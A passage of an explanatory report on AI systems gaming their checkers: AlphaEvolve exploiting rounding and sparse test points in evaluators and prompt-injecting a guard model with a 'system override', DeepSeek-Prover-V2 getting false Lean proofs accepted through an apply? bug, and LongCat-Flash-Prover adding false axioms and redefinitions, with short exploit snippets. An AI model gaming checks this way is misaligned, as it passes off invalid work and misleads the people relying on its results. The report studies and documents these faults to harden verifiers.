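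On Terminal Bench, the repairs still lowered the pass rate for honest solutions by 11 percentage points, even though a language model acted as the solver. In a task about debugging a statistical model, for example, the fixer added a test that compared the agent's calculations with a reference. The test caught agents that only set a flag to report success, but it also rejected solutions that had changed the calculation for legitimate reasons.

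*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026) addresses the same problem. It repairs the checking code together with the rules for what an agent may output, and again tests the result against stronger agents.

Rewriting the checker would not fix some of the remaining tasks. One Terminal Bench task tells the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times before deleting it. The checker runs inside a container, an isolated environment without access to the underlying disk, so it cannot determine whether the agent overwrote the file before deleting it.

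## Numerical loopholes found by AlphaEvolve

An AlphaEvolve program can exploit the arithmetic of the evaluator that scores it, even though it cannot edit the evaluator. Many mathematical conditions cover infinitely many points or require two numbers to be exactly equal, but a computer tests finitely many points and usually rounds its results. A candidate can therefore pass the test while violating the condition.

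AlphaEvolve uses a language model to keep editing the programs that score best. Georgiev and colleagues mostly ran it in what they call search mode, where each program searches for a better object than the best found so far. The program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and may try millions of objects. If one random object in a million exploited a fault, a program that tried a million would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, by the best-of-N formula given earlier. A program that uses the scores to guide its search should need fewer tries.

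Exploiting this kind of loophole doesn't require a language model. *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing* (2026) reports that Gurobi, a conventional optimization program, could exploit the small violations its own settings allowed.

### A function that dips between the test points

Suppose the task is to find the smallest *c* for which *f*(*x*) = *x*² − *x* + *c* is never negative between 0 and 1. The answer is 0.25, because *f*(*x*) is then (*x* − 0.5)², which is zero at *x* = 0.5 and positive everywhere else.

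An evaluator that tests only *x* = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 also accepts *c* = 0.24. The function is then (*x* − 0.4)(*x* − 0.6), which scores better than any valid function but falls to −0.01 halfway between the test points 0.4 and 0.6, where it is zero.

With 501 equal intervals instead of five, the false gain shrinks from 0.01 to about a millionth. But a finer grid helps here only because the candidates are simple curves. If a candidate can be any function, the search can subtract *A* sin²(π*x*/*h*) from it, where *h* is the distance between test points. This leaves the function unchanged at every test point and lowers it by up to *A* in between, however large *A* is and however fine the grid.

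Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their experiments. One cause they list is using a finite set of tests in place of a condition such as positivity.

### Three problems with faulty evaluators

The first problem the team tried concerns the overlap between a function and a shifted copy of itself. The aim is to make the smallest overlap, over all shifts between 0 and 1, as large as possible relative to the square of the function's total area. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the areas by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at finitely many points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method to get an impossibly high score.

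The team says it would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of fixed width. This would remove the fault, because the overlap of such a function with a shifted copy of itself changes linearly between whole-step shifts. The smallest overlap must then occur at one of those shifts or at an end of the range, so a finite test covers every case.

A problem about triangles in graphs exposed a different assumption. A graph's edge density is the share of pairs of points that are joined, and its triangle density is the share of triples that form triangles. The task was to find the lowest possible triangle density for every edge density in very large graphs. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted their densities, joined neighbouring points on the plot with straight lines and measured the area underneath. Smaller areas scored better.

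The true curve bulges above some of those lines. At an edge density of 1/2, a graph needs no triangles, and at 2/3, at least 2/9 of its triples must be triangles. Halfway between these densities, the straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible, which made the area smaller than the true optimum. Every graph it supplied could be genuine, because the error was in the lines between them. The team could recognize the result as impossible because Alexander Razborov had already found the exact curve.

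Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, describes another case in a 2025 blog post, *math discovery at scale*. Paul Erdős had asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. The team wanted a counterexample, and its first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the vertices in almost the same place, which made their distances from any other vertex almost identical.

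The version of the evaluator that Georgiev and colleagues published divides the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If vertices a tiny distance *s* apart produce an error of about *s*, the penalty is about 1/*s*, which grows as the vertices move closer together. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex is equidistant from three others, but none in which every vertex is equidistant from four.

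### Tolerances in circle packing

Open reimplementations of AlphaEvolve often use the problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the evaluator in one of them, OpenEvolve, lets a packing violate the constraints by up to a millionth, while AlphaEvolve's allows no overlap. Under the looser rule, a search could enlarge each radius in any valid packing by half a millionth, which would raise the score by 0.000013 without making any two circles overlap by more than a millionth.

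That is enough to affect a record. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) used OpenEvolve's evaluator for its main run, which scored 2.635983 according to *ThetaEvolve*. A separate run with AlphaEvolve's exact check reached 2.635978. The tolerance could explain the difference, which is less than half of what it could add, but two runs could also differ by chance. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) lists the same 2.635983 for a later version of AlphaEvolve, so the looser check did not create an unattainable record in this case.

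*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) deliberately started with an evaluator that did not check for overlaps or for circles outside the square. The search reached a score of 35.46 with a packing that a correct evaluator scored at zero. After the system added the missing checks, the score fell to 2.607. A later candidate then exposed a much smaller loophole. The new tolerance, 10⁻⁸, was looser than the task's 10⁻¹², so the system tightened it. Because the original fault was deliberate, the experiment cannot show how often such faults occur.

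*SpecEvo* (2026) offers a counterexample from a related task, packing 21 circles into a rectangle. Programs were most often rejected because circles overlapped, but the overlaps were so large that a looser tolerance would have let through almost none of these programs. Typically a program had enlarged the circles or rescaled the layout without rechecking the distances. So programs rarely fall just inside a tolerance by accident. A search that rewards them for doing so might behave differently, because *SpecEvo* gave near misses no score and so its search did not favor them.

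### Misleading a model inside the evaluator

In two side experiments, Georgiev and colleagues let the evolved programs question cheap language models. In one, a program had to identify a hidden function by questioning a model that had the function but was instructed not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found questions that made the model reveal the formula, and the best programs extracted it as quickly as possible. The team then limited the model to answering "yes" or "no", which stopped the leak, but its answers were often wrong.

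The other experiment was a logic puzzle with prizes of $0, $100 and $110 behind three doors. A program could ask the guards two yes-or-no questions. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third guard's honesty depended on the question. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should have won $110 every time, but they won only $83 on average because the cheap models playing the guards could not follow convoluted questions.

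Simpler wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's language model then proposed *prompt injection* (inserting text that overrides another model's instructions), explaining that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". The final program announced a system override, ordered the guard to tell the truth, and won $110 in all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

The model stated its plan, which is much better evidence of a deliberate exploit than an irregular function, since a program that was only trying to raise its score could also produce one. But the evaluator was also at fault, because it had given a correct solution too low a score, and the exploit compensated for that error.

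### What the repairs cost

An evaluator can score conservatively by assuming the worst case for whatever it has not measured. In the example with *c*, the slope of *f* is never steeper than 1 and no point is more than 0.1 from a test point, so if *f* is at least 0.1 at all six test points, it cannot be negative anywhere. But an evaluator that requires this rejects every *c* below 0.34, including many valid ones.

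*Interval arithmetic* calculates with ranges instead of single numbers and rounds them outwards, so the true value always lies inside. When *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6, *x*² is between 0.16 and 0.36, so *f*(*x*) = *x*² − *x* + *c* is between *c* − 0.44 and *c* − 0.04. For this calculation to prove that *f* is never negative on the interval, *c* must be at least 0.44. The range is too wide because the method treats *x*² and *x* as if they could vary independently.

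| Evaluator | Lowest *c* accepted, 5 intervals | Lowest *c* accepted, 501 intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test points only | 0.24 (invalid) | 0.249999 (invalid) |
| Test points with an allowance for the slope | 0.34 | 0.251 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.252 |

Both safe methods come within 1 per cent of the right answer, but they need about a hundred times as many calculations for each candidate.

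The team fixed the triangle problem with conservative scoring. Adding edges to a graph can raise the minimum triangle density by at most three times the increase in edge density. The new evaluator therefore draws a flat line to the left of each plotted point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and the true curve must lie below all of these lines. With only the points at 1/2 and 2/3, the bound halfway between them is 0.222, nearly twice the true value. AlphaEvolve could improve its score only by supplying real graphs with edge densities between the plotted points, and it converged on the correct curve.

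The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can turn a corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path as a list of positions, so a sofa could pass through a wall while moving from one position to the next. To prevent this, Tao and colleagues counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time. In a three-dimensional version, the best sofa has a guaranteed volume of 1.81, which is less than 2 per cent below its estimated volume of 1.84 and still above the 1.77 of the better earlier design.

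According to Tao, conservative scoring also let the team leave the choice of grid to AlphaEvolve. This would be risky with an ordinary evaluator, because a candidate could use a grid that hid its faults, but under conservative scoring a coarse grid lowers the candidate's score.

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by using whole numbers and fractions, but it is slower and can narrow the search. For a problem about how often points lie on lines, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes. This made the test exact but ruled out arrangements that don't fit on a whole-number grid.

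Making the tolerance smaller takes less work but is less reliable. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) gives a series of wrong statistical formulas with errors of (1/2)^(*r*+1). A checker with a tolerance of one in a million accepts them from *r* = 19 onwards, and one with a smaller tolerance still accepts them once *r* is large enough.

Researchers can also search with fast, approximate arithmetic and prove only the final result. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used this approach to bound how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. AlphaEvolve edited an optimization program that took about five hours per run on one GPU. The researchers then converted the best solution to fractions, recalculated everything exactly, and replaced each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the direction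 that keeps the bound valid. The proof ensures that the published bound is correct, but the search can still waste days of computing time on a loophole.

Only some of the 2025 results have this kind of proof. AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that all of them touched a central one, with a total overlap so small that a theorem guarantees an exact arrangement nearby. For *spherical designs*, sets of points on a sphere whose averages match those of the whole sphere for certain polynomials, the team accepted errors below 10⁻⁸ and left the proofs to future work. Those constructions are very precise candidates, and one could be wrong even without an exploit.

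Simulations of physical systems usually have no exact answer to check against. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), early searches for better solar structures got extremely high scores with floating tiers and with designs that exploited the coarse steps of the optics simulator. A coding agent and a human expert repeatedly inspected the results, patched the simulator or the scoring, and reran the search.

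*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) instead has a second agent read the code of each candidate that passes, and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents of later programs. This should catch a program that contains stored answers, but it is less suited to numerical loopholes, because an ordinary optimization program can produce an invalid object.

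### How many problems were affected

Tao calls AlphaEvolve "extremely good at locating 'exploits'", but neither he nor the joint paper reports how many of the 67 problems were affected. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) states that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Those figures describe the final results, after the team had repaired its evaluators, so they don't measure how often exploits appeared along the way.

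The two accounts identify exploits of the evaluator in three of the 67 problems, or 4.5 per cent. The true figure could be much higher, because the team took precautions on several other problems, such as rejecting points that were too close together or nearly in line, without saying whether an exploit had prompted them. A count of problems also doesn't show how many runs or candidates were exploits. The closest figure to a rate is for the overlap problem, on which AlphaEvolve "always eventually" cheated, but the paper doesn't say how many runs there were.

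The polygon and triangle cases support different parts of the argument from optimization pressure. Nobody knows of a polygon that meets Erdős's condition, and if none exists, every polygon the evaluator accepts must be an exploit. The triangle problem did have a valid solution, which AlphaEvolve found after the repair. Before then, the exploit won because the evaluator gave it a better score than the correct answer.

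## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the proofs its checker wrongly accepted

A Lean proof is either valid or invalid, whereas an AlphaEvolve evaluator usually has to round numbers. But a harness can still get Lean's result wrong. In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover trained on proofs that its harness accepted. Within a day, Lean users found that some of the accepted proofs were invalid.

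### The prover and its reward

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe two models in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. To produce training data, they had a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, break hard theorems into smaller claims and write a Lean outline with `sorry` in place of each missing proof. A 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to fill the gaps. During expert iteration, they concentrated on problems that earlier versions of the prover had not solved.

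In the reinforcement learning that followed, each round generated 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in all. A proof received a reward of 1 if it passed the checker and 0 otherwise, apart from a penalty early in training for departing from the outline.

The team tested the models on Lean 4.9.0, which dates from July 2024. With up to 8,192 attempts per problem, the large model proved 88.9 per cent of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark drawn mostly from school competitions. On PutnamBench, a much harder set from an undergraduate competition, it solved 49 of 658 problems with up to 1,024 attempts at each.

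Both models can write a proof straight away or reason in words first. The PutnamBench results for the two modes contain an oddity:

| Model | Solved without written reasoning | Solved with written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters | 23 | 11 |
| 671 billion parameters | 16 | 49 |

On miniF2F, the small model did better with written reasoning than without it, and the large model beat it in both modes. On PutnamBench, the small model did better without written reasoning, and in that mode it also beat the large model, which is almost a hundred times its size.

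Ren and colleagues noticed this and saw it as a good result. The small model had solved 13 problems that the large one had not, which raised the combined total to 62. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they reported that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into an ordinary whole number. They suggested that this technique helped with problems that require "nuanced manipulation of cardinal values", and printed two examples in an appendix.

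### How the Lean community found the fault

Jiang (2025) announced the PutnamBench record on 30 April in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum. The first replies were mostly admiring. The next day Wang Jingting, who had been trying the small model, pointed out that both proofs in the appendix used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance without it. Jason Rute, who works on AI theorem proving, agreed that something looked wrong, because the proof ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. Marco Dos Santos then ran the first proof through another group's checker, which classed it as valid only if `sorry` was allowed.

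Finding the cause took longer, because Lean's behaviour depended on the version. Auguste Poiroux rechecked the published miniF2F solutions on Lean 4.9.0 and saw no problem. Pietro Monticone then pointed to a solution that relied on `apply?`. A recent version of Lean printed a warning that this proof used `sorry`, but version 4.9.0 did not.

The first explanations people proposed were wrong. Several people blamed the REPL, a program that passes code to Lean and returns its messages. Others suspected a limit on how many messages a code editor displays. Poiroux wondered whether the model had learned to hide error messages among the hundreds of suggestions that `apply?` can print. About 18 hours after Wang's post, Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the faulty proofs to a three-line example that Lean 4.9.0 wrongly accepted even without the REPL.

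### Two mistakes that hid each other

Zhu's example, leaving out the line that imports `Type*`, is:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

`False` is a statement that has no valid proof. Lean 4.9.0 nevertheless processed the file without printing an error or a warning, for these reasons:

1. `apply?` searches Lean's library for theorems that might help and prints them as suggestions. If none of them finishes the proof, it fills the gap with a placeholder, which spares people an error about a step they are still working on.
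2. Lean has two kinds of placeholder. An author writes an ordinary `sorry`, while Lean's own code inserts a *synthetic* one after something has failed. Lean hides later messages that contain a synthetic placeholder, on the assumption that they only repeat an earlier error. Code that inserts one must therefore report an error first, and `apply?` did not.
3. Lean sorts types into numbered levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes like the set of all sets. `Type*` introduces a new universe level into the proof. The theorem's statement does not mention that level, and Lean treats this as an error.
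4. The error message contained the proof, and the proof contained the synthetic placeholder, so Lean hid the message. The error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem any further.
5. Lean therefore never registered the theorem or sent it to the proof kernel. It also never reached the stage at which it would have warned about `sorry`.

Using `apply?` on a false statement makes Lean 4.9.0 warn about `sorry`, and an unresolved universe level normally produces an error. When a proof had both problems, Lean gave neither the warning nor the error.

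In the PutnamBench proofs, `Cardinal.toNat` had the same effect as `Type*`, because set sizes also have a universe level. A forum user, RexWang, gave a short example that "proves" *k* ≤ *n* for any two whole numbers. The first step restates this false claim in a more complicated form, that *k* is at most `Cardinal.toNat` of *n*, with `apply?` as its only proof. The second step correctly simplifies `Cardinal.toNat` of *n* to *n*, which is trivial.

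None of these theorems reached Lean's proof kernel, so the kernel never accepted them. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, showed that a later line could not use `f`, the supposed proof of `False`, because Lean treated `f` as an unknown name.

DeepSeek's checker missed this because it examined only Lean's messages. Huajian Xin, a co-author who also worked on version 1.5 of the prover, told the forum that the checker for version 1.5 relied on warnings and that version 2 should use the same mechanism. Ren and colleagues also say they kept version 1.5's testing environment.

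Some stricter checks would also have missed the fault. Building the whole project reported success. So did the replay tool lean4checker, because Lean had stored no proof for it to replay. The command that lists a theorem's axioms did expose the fault, but only through an error that the theorem didn't exist. Rob Lewis's autograder for student homework also caught it, because it checks the submission against a list of assigned theorems, whereas a check that starts from the submitted proofs can't detect that one is missing.

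Lean 4.13.0 had already removed this form of the fault by moving the universe check to a later stage. Zhu traced the change, then found a variant that still worked in the version current at the time. The developers fixed that variant in version 4.20.0. Updating Lean would have blocked the exploit that DeepSeek's model found, although nobody on the forum seems to have known about the fault before the model used it.

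### Why one tactic did not solve everything

While the cause was still unclear, Rute asked why the model didn't use `apply?` everywhere if it could close any goal. A text search found `apply?` in only one of the released miniF2F solutions. Leni Aniva, who develops another tool for connecting models to Lean, guessed that the model had not trained long enough to settle on a single trick.

According to Zhu's diagnosis, the checker wrongly accepted a proof containing `apply?` only when the proof also had an unresolved universe level. Otherwise, `apply?` produced a warning and the attempt earned no reward. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in a thousand uses `apply?` on a step it can't finish and, independently, one in a thousand has an unresolved universe level. Only one attempt in a million would have both. Because the reward was yes-or-no, the search could not have built up to the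 combination gradually.

Once the checker accepts a proof that combines `Cardinal.toNat` and `apply?`, training on that proof makes the model more likely to use each of them, and to use them together. That would explain why the small model used `Cardinal.toNat` so often in problems where it had no obvious purpose. Xin had not seen `apply?` in any of version 1.5's proofs, which also suggests that the pattern arose in training.

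It is less clear which stage of training taught the model this habit. Ren and colleagues credited reinforcement learning, but they describe it mainly as a way to improve the mode that writes out its reasoning, and the unusual results came from the mode that doesn't. They trained that mode with expert iteration, which could also have taught the habit.

There is also no good evidence that the model intended to exploit the fault. Its use of `Cardinal.toNat` looks deliberate to a reader who knows about the fault, but repeatedly selecting accepted proofs could produce the same pattern. In this mode, the model writes no reasoning that could show which explanation is right.

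### How many proofs were affected

DeepSeek released solutions to 439 miniF2F problems, 217 from the test half of the benchmark and 222 from the validation half. Forum members rechecked all of them and confirmed one exploit, or 0.23 per cent of the released solutions. It was in the validation half, so the 88.9 per cent score on the test problems did not change. A second proof failed at first, but only because it needed about 18 gigabytes of memory.

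The affected theorem states that if *n* non-negative numbers multiply to 1, their sum is at least *n*. This is true, but the step that the model left to `apply?` is false. The step was meant to state that the average of *m* non-negative numbers is at least the *m*th root of their product, and the model wrote that root as the product to the power 1/*m*. Since 1 and *m* are whole numbers here, Lean rounds the quotient down, which gives 0 whenever *m* is 2 or more. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so the step states that the average of any two or more non-negative numbers is at least 1. Two zeros are a counterexample, so once the model had written that step, it could complete the proof only with an exploit.

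The 7-billion-parameter prover is a likelier source of this proof than the large model. The first version of the paper says that the validation results came from the training process, in which the smaller prover filled in the outlines. The large model separately attempted only the problems left over, and it added two solutions, both in another category. The developer of a tool for rechecking proofs, who posts as GasStationManager, inferred instead that the large model had written the proof, and the revised paper does lower that model's validation score in the relevant category from 18 out of 18 to 17. If the smaller prover wrote it, the exploit probably went into the training data, because the team trained on validation problems and kept every proof that passed.

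The other two known exploits are the PutnamBench proofs in the appendix, for problems from 2005 and 2007. Both came from the small model. Zhu reproduced the first, but forum members could not get the second to run as printed, apparently because its indentation was wrong. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, summarized the discussion for DeepSeek's staff and counted "at least three" exploits in total.

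The large model's PutnamBench results held up much better. Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, had raised doubts about the PutnamBench proofs after reading the forum (InfoQ, 2025). But in June, PutnamBench's maintainer, George Tsoukalas, reported that all 49 of the large model's proofs had passed GasStationManager's tool, which compares each submission with the original theorem.

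Tsoukalas also found that two of the 49 statements contained mistakes that made them much easier than intended. With those corrected, the large model's total fell to 47 of 657. The `apply?` fault did not reduce its total. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, which presents a later prover that solved 86, also uses the corrected figure.

The large model failed to solve 600 problems, not counting a few that the team had excluded because they did not work with Lean 4.9.0. It made 1,024 attempts at each, or about 614,000 in total, and the checker accepted none of them, although a single exploit would have made a problem appear solved. If the attempts were independent, the model's exploit rate on these problems was probably below five per million attempts. Attempts at the same problem tend to resemble one another, so the real upper bound is higher, but the exploit must have been very rare for this model.

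The small model's rate could be much higher, based on the published record. If the two printed proofs are among the 23 PutnamBench problems it solved without written reasoning, exploits make up at least 9 per cent of those results. If all 13 problems that the large model missed were exploits, they make up at least 57 per cent. The problems' difficulty alone can't explain the difference between the models, since both faced the same problems. The small model had evidently learned the combination, while the large model either hadn't learned it or almost never used it.

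DeepSeek revised its paper in July 2025. According to posts in Jiang's thread, the new version acknowledges that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. It still describes the behaviour as "noticeably absent" from the large model's outputs, the same phrase the first version used when it presented the behaviour as a skill. The company also removed the faulty miniF2F proof from its released solutions.

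### Whose bug it was

Rute at first thought that an AI had found and exploited a bug in Lean, and briefly called it a soundness bug. Patrick Massot, a mathematician who uses Lean, objected that the term refers to a fault in the proof kernel, which had worked correctly. Massot thought the main fault was in an AI pipeline that never checked whether the kernel had accepted the proof. Rute dropped the term but kept the argument, replying that almost all Lean users trust the same messages and that a student could have used the same trick to cheat on an assignment.

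Part of that exchange concerned a different bug, which Zhu had found while investigating the miniF2F proof. Lean 4.19 could report that a theorem used no axioms even when its proof used `sorry`. Rute suspected that the model had exploited this bug, in which case even a careful developer could have missed it. Deming Xu then found that Lean 4.18 listed the axioms correctly, so the bug could not have helped the model, which used Lean 4.9.0. Lean 4.19 also printed an error when the bug occurred, so a harness that checked Lean's messages would have rejected the proof.

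Zhu at first sided with Massot, arguing that the model had fooled DeepSeek's pipeline and that the universe problem had turned up in the same proof by coincidence. The three-line example changed Zhu's mind the next day. The small model had brought in `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue", and this made the errors disappear. Zhu withdrew much of the earlier argument and now thought the model had discovered and exploited a fault in Lean.

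Morrison called the problem a bad "user interface bug", but held that any AI pipeline should confirm that the theorem it claims to have proved exists. For comparison, a user can redefine Lean's `theorem` command to do nothing, and Lean will then process a file of false theorems without reporting an error. Zhu accepted that the two cases are much the same at the level of the proof kernel, but pointed out that DeepSeek's proofs looked legitimate because they redefined nothing and used only standard tactics.

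Massot and Morrison were right about what failed. No false theorem entered Lean, and one extra command per proof would have exposed the exploit. But the message that DeepSeek relied on was wrong because of a mistake in Lean's own front end, and the advice available at the time did not help much. Even in the list for DeepSeek, Rute called lean4checker the "gold standard" but conceded that it would have missed this fault if used alone. Rute wanted the Lean community to provide a standard, easy-to-use checking tool for developers.

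In reply to that list, GasStationManager argued that any model trained by reinforcement learning will keep using an exploit once it has found one. Listing the axioms would have caught this exploit but might not catch the next one. GasStationManager therefore advised developers to use the safest available checks during training, even if slower, because a fault found later may have wasted much of the computing time.

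## Unsound tactics and altered environments in later provers

DeepSeek's small prover got false proofs accepted only because two mistakes in Lean happened to hide each other. In March 2026 the Chinese company Meituan described a prover that had found much easier ways to cheat, because its harness let it rewrite everything in a Lean file except the theorem it had to prove. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the tricks into nine patterns in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*.

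### Editing the file around the theorem

LongCat-Flash-Prover has 560 billion parameters and can send drafts to Lean, read the error messages and try again. During reinforcement learning, the harness rewarded a file if it compiled and the target theorem still had its original definition. The model could change the rest of the file, since long proofs often need extra imports and helper lemmas. Around the 80th training step, the pass rate rose sharply, and the developers investigated.

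Some of the tricks add an assumption from which anything follows. In schematic form:

```
axiom shortcut : False
theorem target : HardClaim := shortcut.elim
```

The first line asserts a falsehood without proof, and the second derives the target from it. Lean permits this because users sometimes have good reasons to add an axiom. The `variable` command can have the same effect less visibly, by adding a contradictory premise to the theorems that follow it.

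Other tricks change what the statement means while leaving its text alone. Wang and colleagues illustrate them with a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition about a non-empty set *S* of positive whole numbers. Whenever *n* is in *S*, so is every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, and the task is to show that *S* contains every positive whole number. One extra line makes this trivial:

```
local instance : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
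```

It makes Lean treat every natural number as a divisor of every other. Since *S* has at least one member, every positive number now counts as a divisor of the difference for that member, and so belongs to *S*. Redefining powers to always equal 0 also works, because every number divides 0.

The command `#exit` makes Lean stop reading. If it appears above the target theorem, Lean never reaches the missing proof, but a text comparison still finds the right statement. The keyword `unsafe` switches off the protection against circular definitions, so a theorem can cite itself. New notation and macros can change how Lean reads the lines after them. The crudest trick, which the original harness already checked for, replaces the target theorem with a trivial one of the same name.

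The catalogue's code samples contain comments, including one about secretly changing the theorem. The developers wrote these samples as demonstrations, so the comments are not evidence of whether the model meant to cheat.

The tricks shown here exploit a fault in the harness and don't need a bug in Lean. Lean processed the files correctly, but the files no longer had the meaning that the harness relied on.

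### Training after the repair

To detect the tricks, Wang and colleagues wrote a small parser that turns a Lean file into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its parts. The repaired harness compares this tree with that of the original problem and rejects files with forbidden additions. The developers then went back to step 80 and resumed training. They tested a model from each run on 1,024 training problems:

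| Checks passed | Faulty reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Target statement also matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Syntax tree also passes | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The old harness would have accepted 999 of the first model's proofs, but 713 of these failed the new check, an exploit rate of 71 per cent. The retrained model's rate was still 29 per cent (203 of 702), perhaps because it had already learned to exploit the harness by step 80. Both rates may be somewhat too high, since a strict parser can also reject files that contain no exploit, and the developers give no error rate for theirs.

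After the DeepSeek case, Chris Bailey asked in *A better Lean checker*, the thread that Rute (2025) opened, whether a model that fools its checker becomes worse at proving theorems or whether only the reported results are wrong. The two LongCat models started from the same point, and the one trained with the repaired reward produced 75 per cent more valid proofs. So training with the faulty reward produced a weaker prover, but without a figure for step 80, it is unclear whether the cheating model lost ability or only failed to gain it.

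The exploit took over quickly because it was easy to reuse. A false axiom takes one line and proves every theorem in the training set, so once training had made that line more likely, the model could earn a reward on almost any problem. DeepSeek's model, by contrast, had to combine `apply?` with an unresolved universe level, which would rarely happen by chance.

With the stricter checks in place, the final LongCat-Flash-Prover proved 97.1 per cent of the miniF2F test problems with up to 72 attempts at each, and 41.5 per cent of PutnamBench with up to 118 attempts. The developers report no benchmark scores for the cheating model, so it is unknown how much the exploits would have raised the scores.

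### A tree search with Lean as its reward

A search can also collect exploits without further training if the prover already tends to produce them. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) builds a tree search around existing provers, including DeepSeek's small model. The same model suggests four possible next steps in plain English (as the *decomposer*), scores each suggestion (as the *critic*), and writes complete Lean proofs that follow it (as the *generator*). A suggestion's reward is its critic score, between 0 and 1, plus the share of its proofs that compile without a visible `sorry`.

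The search then chooses where to continue by following the branch with the highest value of

*Q* + √(2 ln *N* / *n*),

where *Q* is the branch's average reward so far, *n* is the number of visits to it and *N* is the number of visits to its parent. The second term favours branches that the search has seldom tried. Lean's error messages never reach the model. An exploit that compiles raises *Q* as much as a valid proof does, so the search could in principle keep returning to branches where exploits work.

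After the search, Vamshi and Yang asked Lean for the axioms behind every proof that had compiled. They removed those that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that stands behind a `sorry`. For DeepSeek's small model on the 659 problems of PutnamBench, the audit removed up to 44 per cent of the solutions:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
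| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the exploits to the search, and their figures support that. At 128 attempts, the tree search found more than twice as many exploits as plain sampling, but also two and a half times as many valid proofs, so exploits made up a similar share of the solutions from each method. The simple model of a yes-or-no checker predicts this if a search makes all successes more likely. The rise in that share from 31 to 44 per cent for plain sampling fits the prediction that longer searches add results from harder problems. But these percentages come from single runs, with only 13 and 18 solutions, so the rise could easily be chance.

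The audit also changed which prover looked best. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model appeared to beat Goedel-Prover-V2-8B by 44 problems to 36. After the audit, DeepSeek's count fell to 25, while the Goedel model's stayed at 36 because none of its proofs depended on `sorryAx`.

DeepSeek's model produced no successful exploits on the other three benchmarks. On miniF2F, it made about 312,000 attempts with each method (five runs of 256 attempts at each of 244 problems), several times as many as on PutnamBench. The prover seems to have written working exploits far less often on these easier problems, contrary to the simple model's assumption of a constant exploit probability. For the two physics benchmarks, Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model lacked the knowledge of the subject's Lean definitions needed to set up the exploit.

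One of the rejected proofs concerns towers of powers of 2. Let *T*(*n*) be a tower of *n* twos, so that *T*(3) = 2^(2^2) = 16. The theorem states that *T*(*n*) and *T*(*n* − 1) leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. The model set up an induction, which required deriving the claim for *k* + 1 from the claim for *k*. But knowing the remainders on division by *k* is little help with division by *k* + 1. The model tried a series of tactics on this step, ending with `apply?`, and Lean compiled the result.

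Vamshi and Yang attribute this to the same `apply?` fault that DeepSeek's model exploited in Lean 4.9.0, and report that it persists in 4.15.0, the version they used. In the earlier case, though, Lean never registered the theorem, so asking for its axioms produced an error. Here Lean registered the theorem and listed `sorryAx` among its axioms. The printed proof also doesn't use `Cardinal.toNat`, so a harness that searched for the old pattern would have missed it.

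### When compiled code decides a proof

Wang and colleagues' nine patterns do not include `native_decide`, the tactic that accepts the result of compiled code. One of their example proof outlines uses the tactic to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24.

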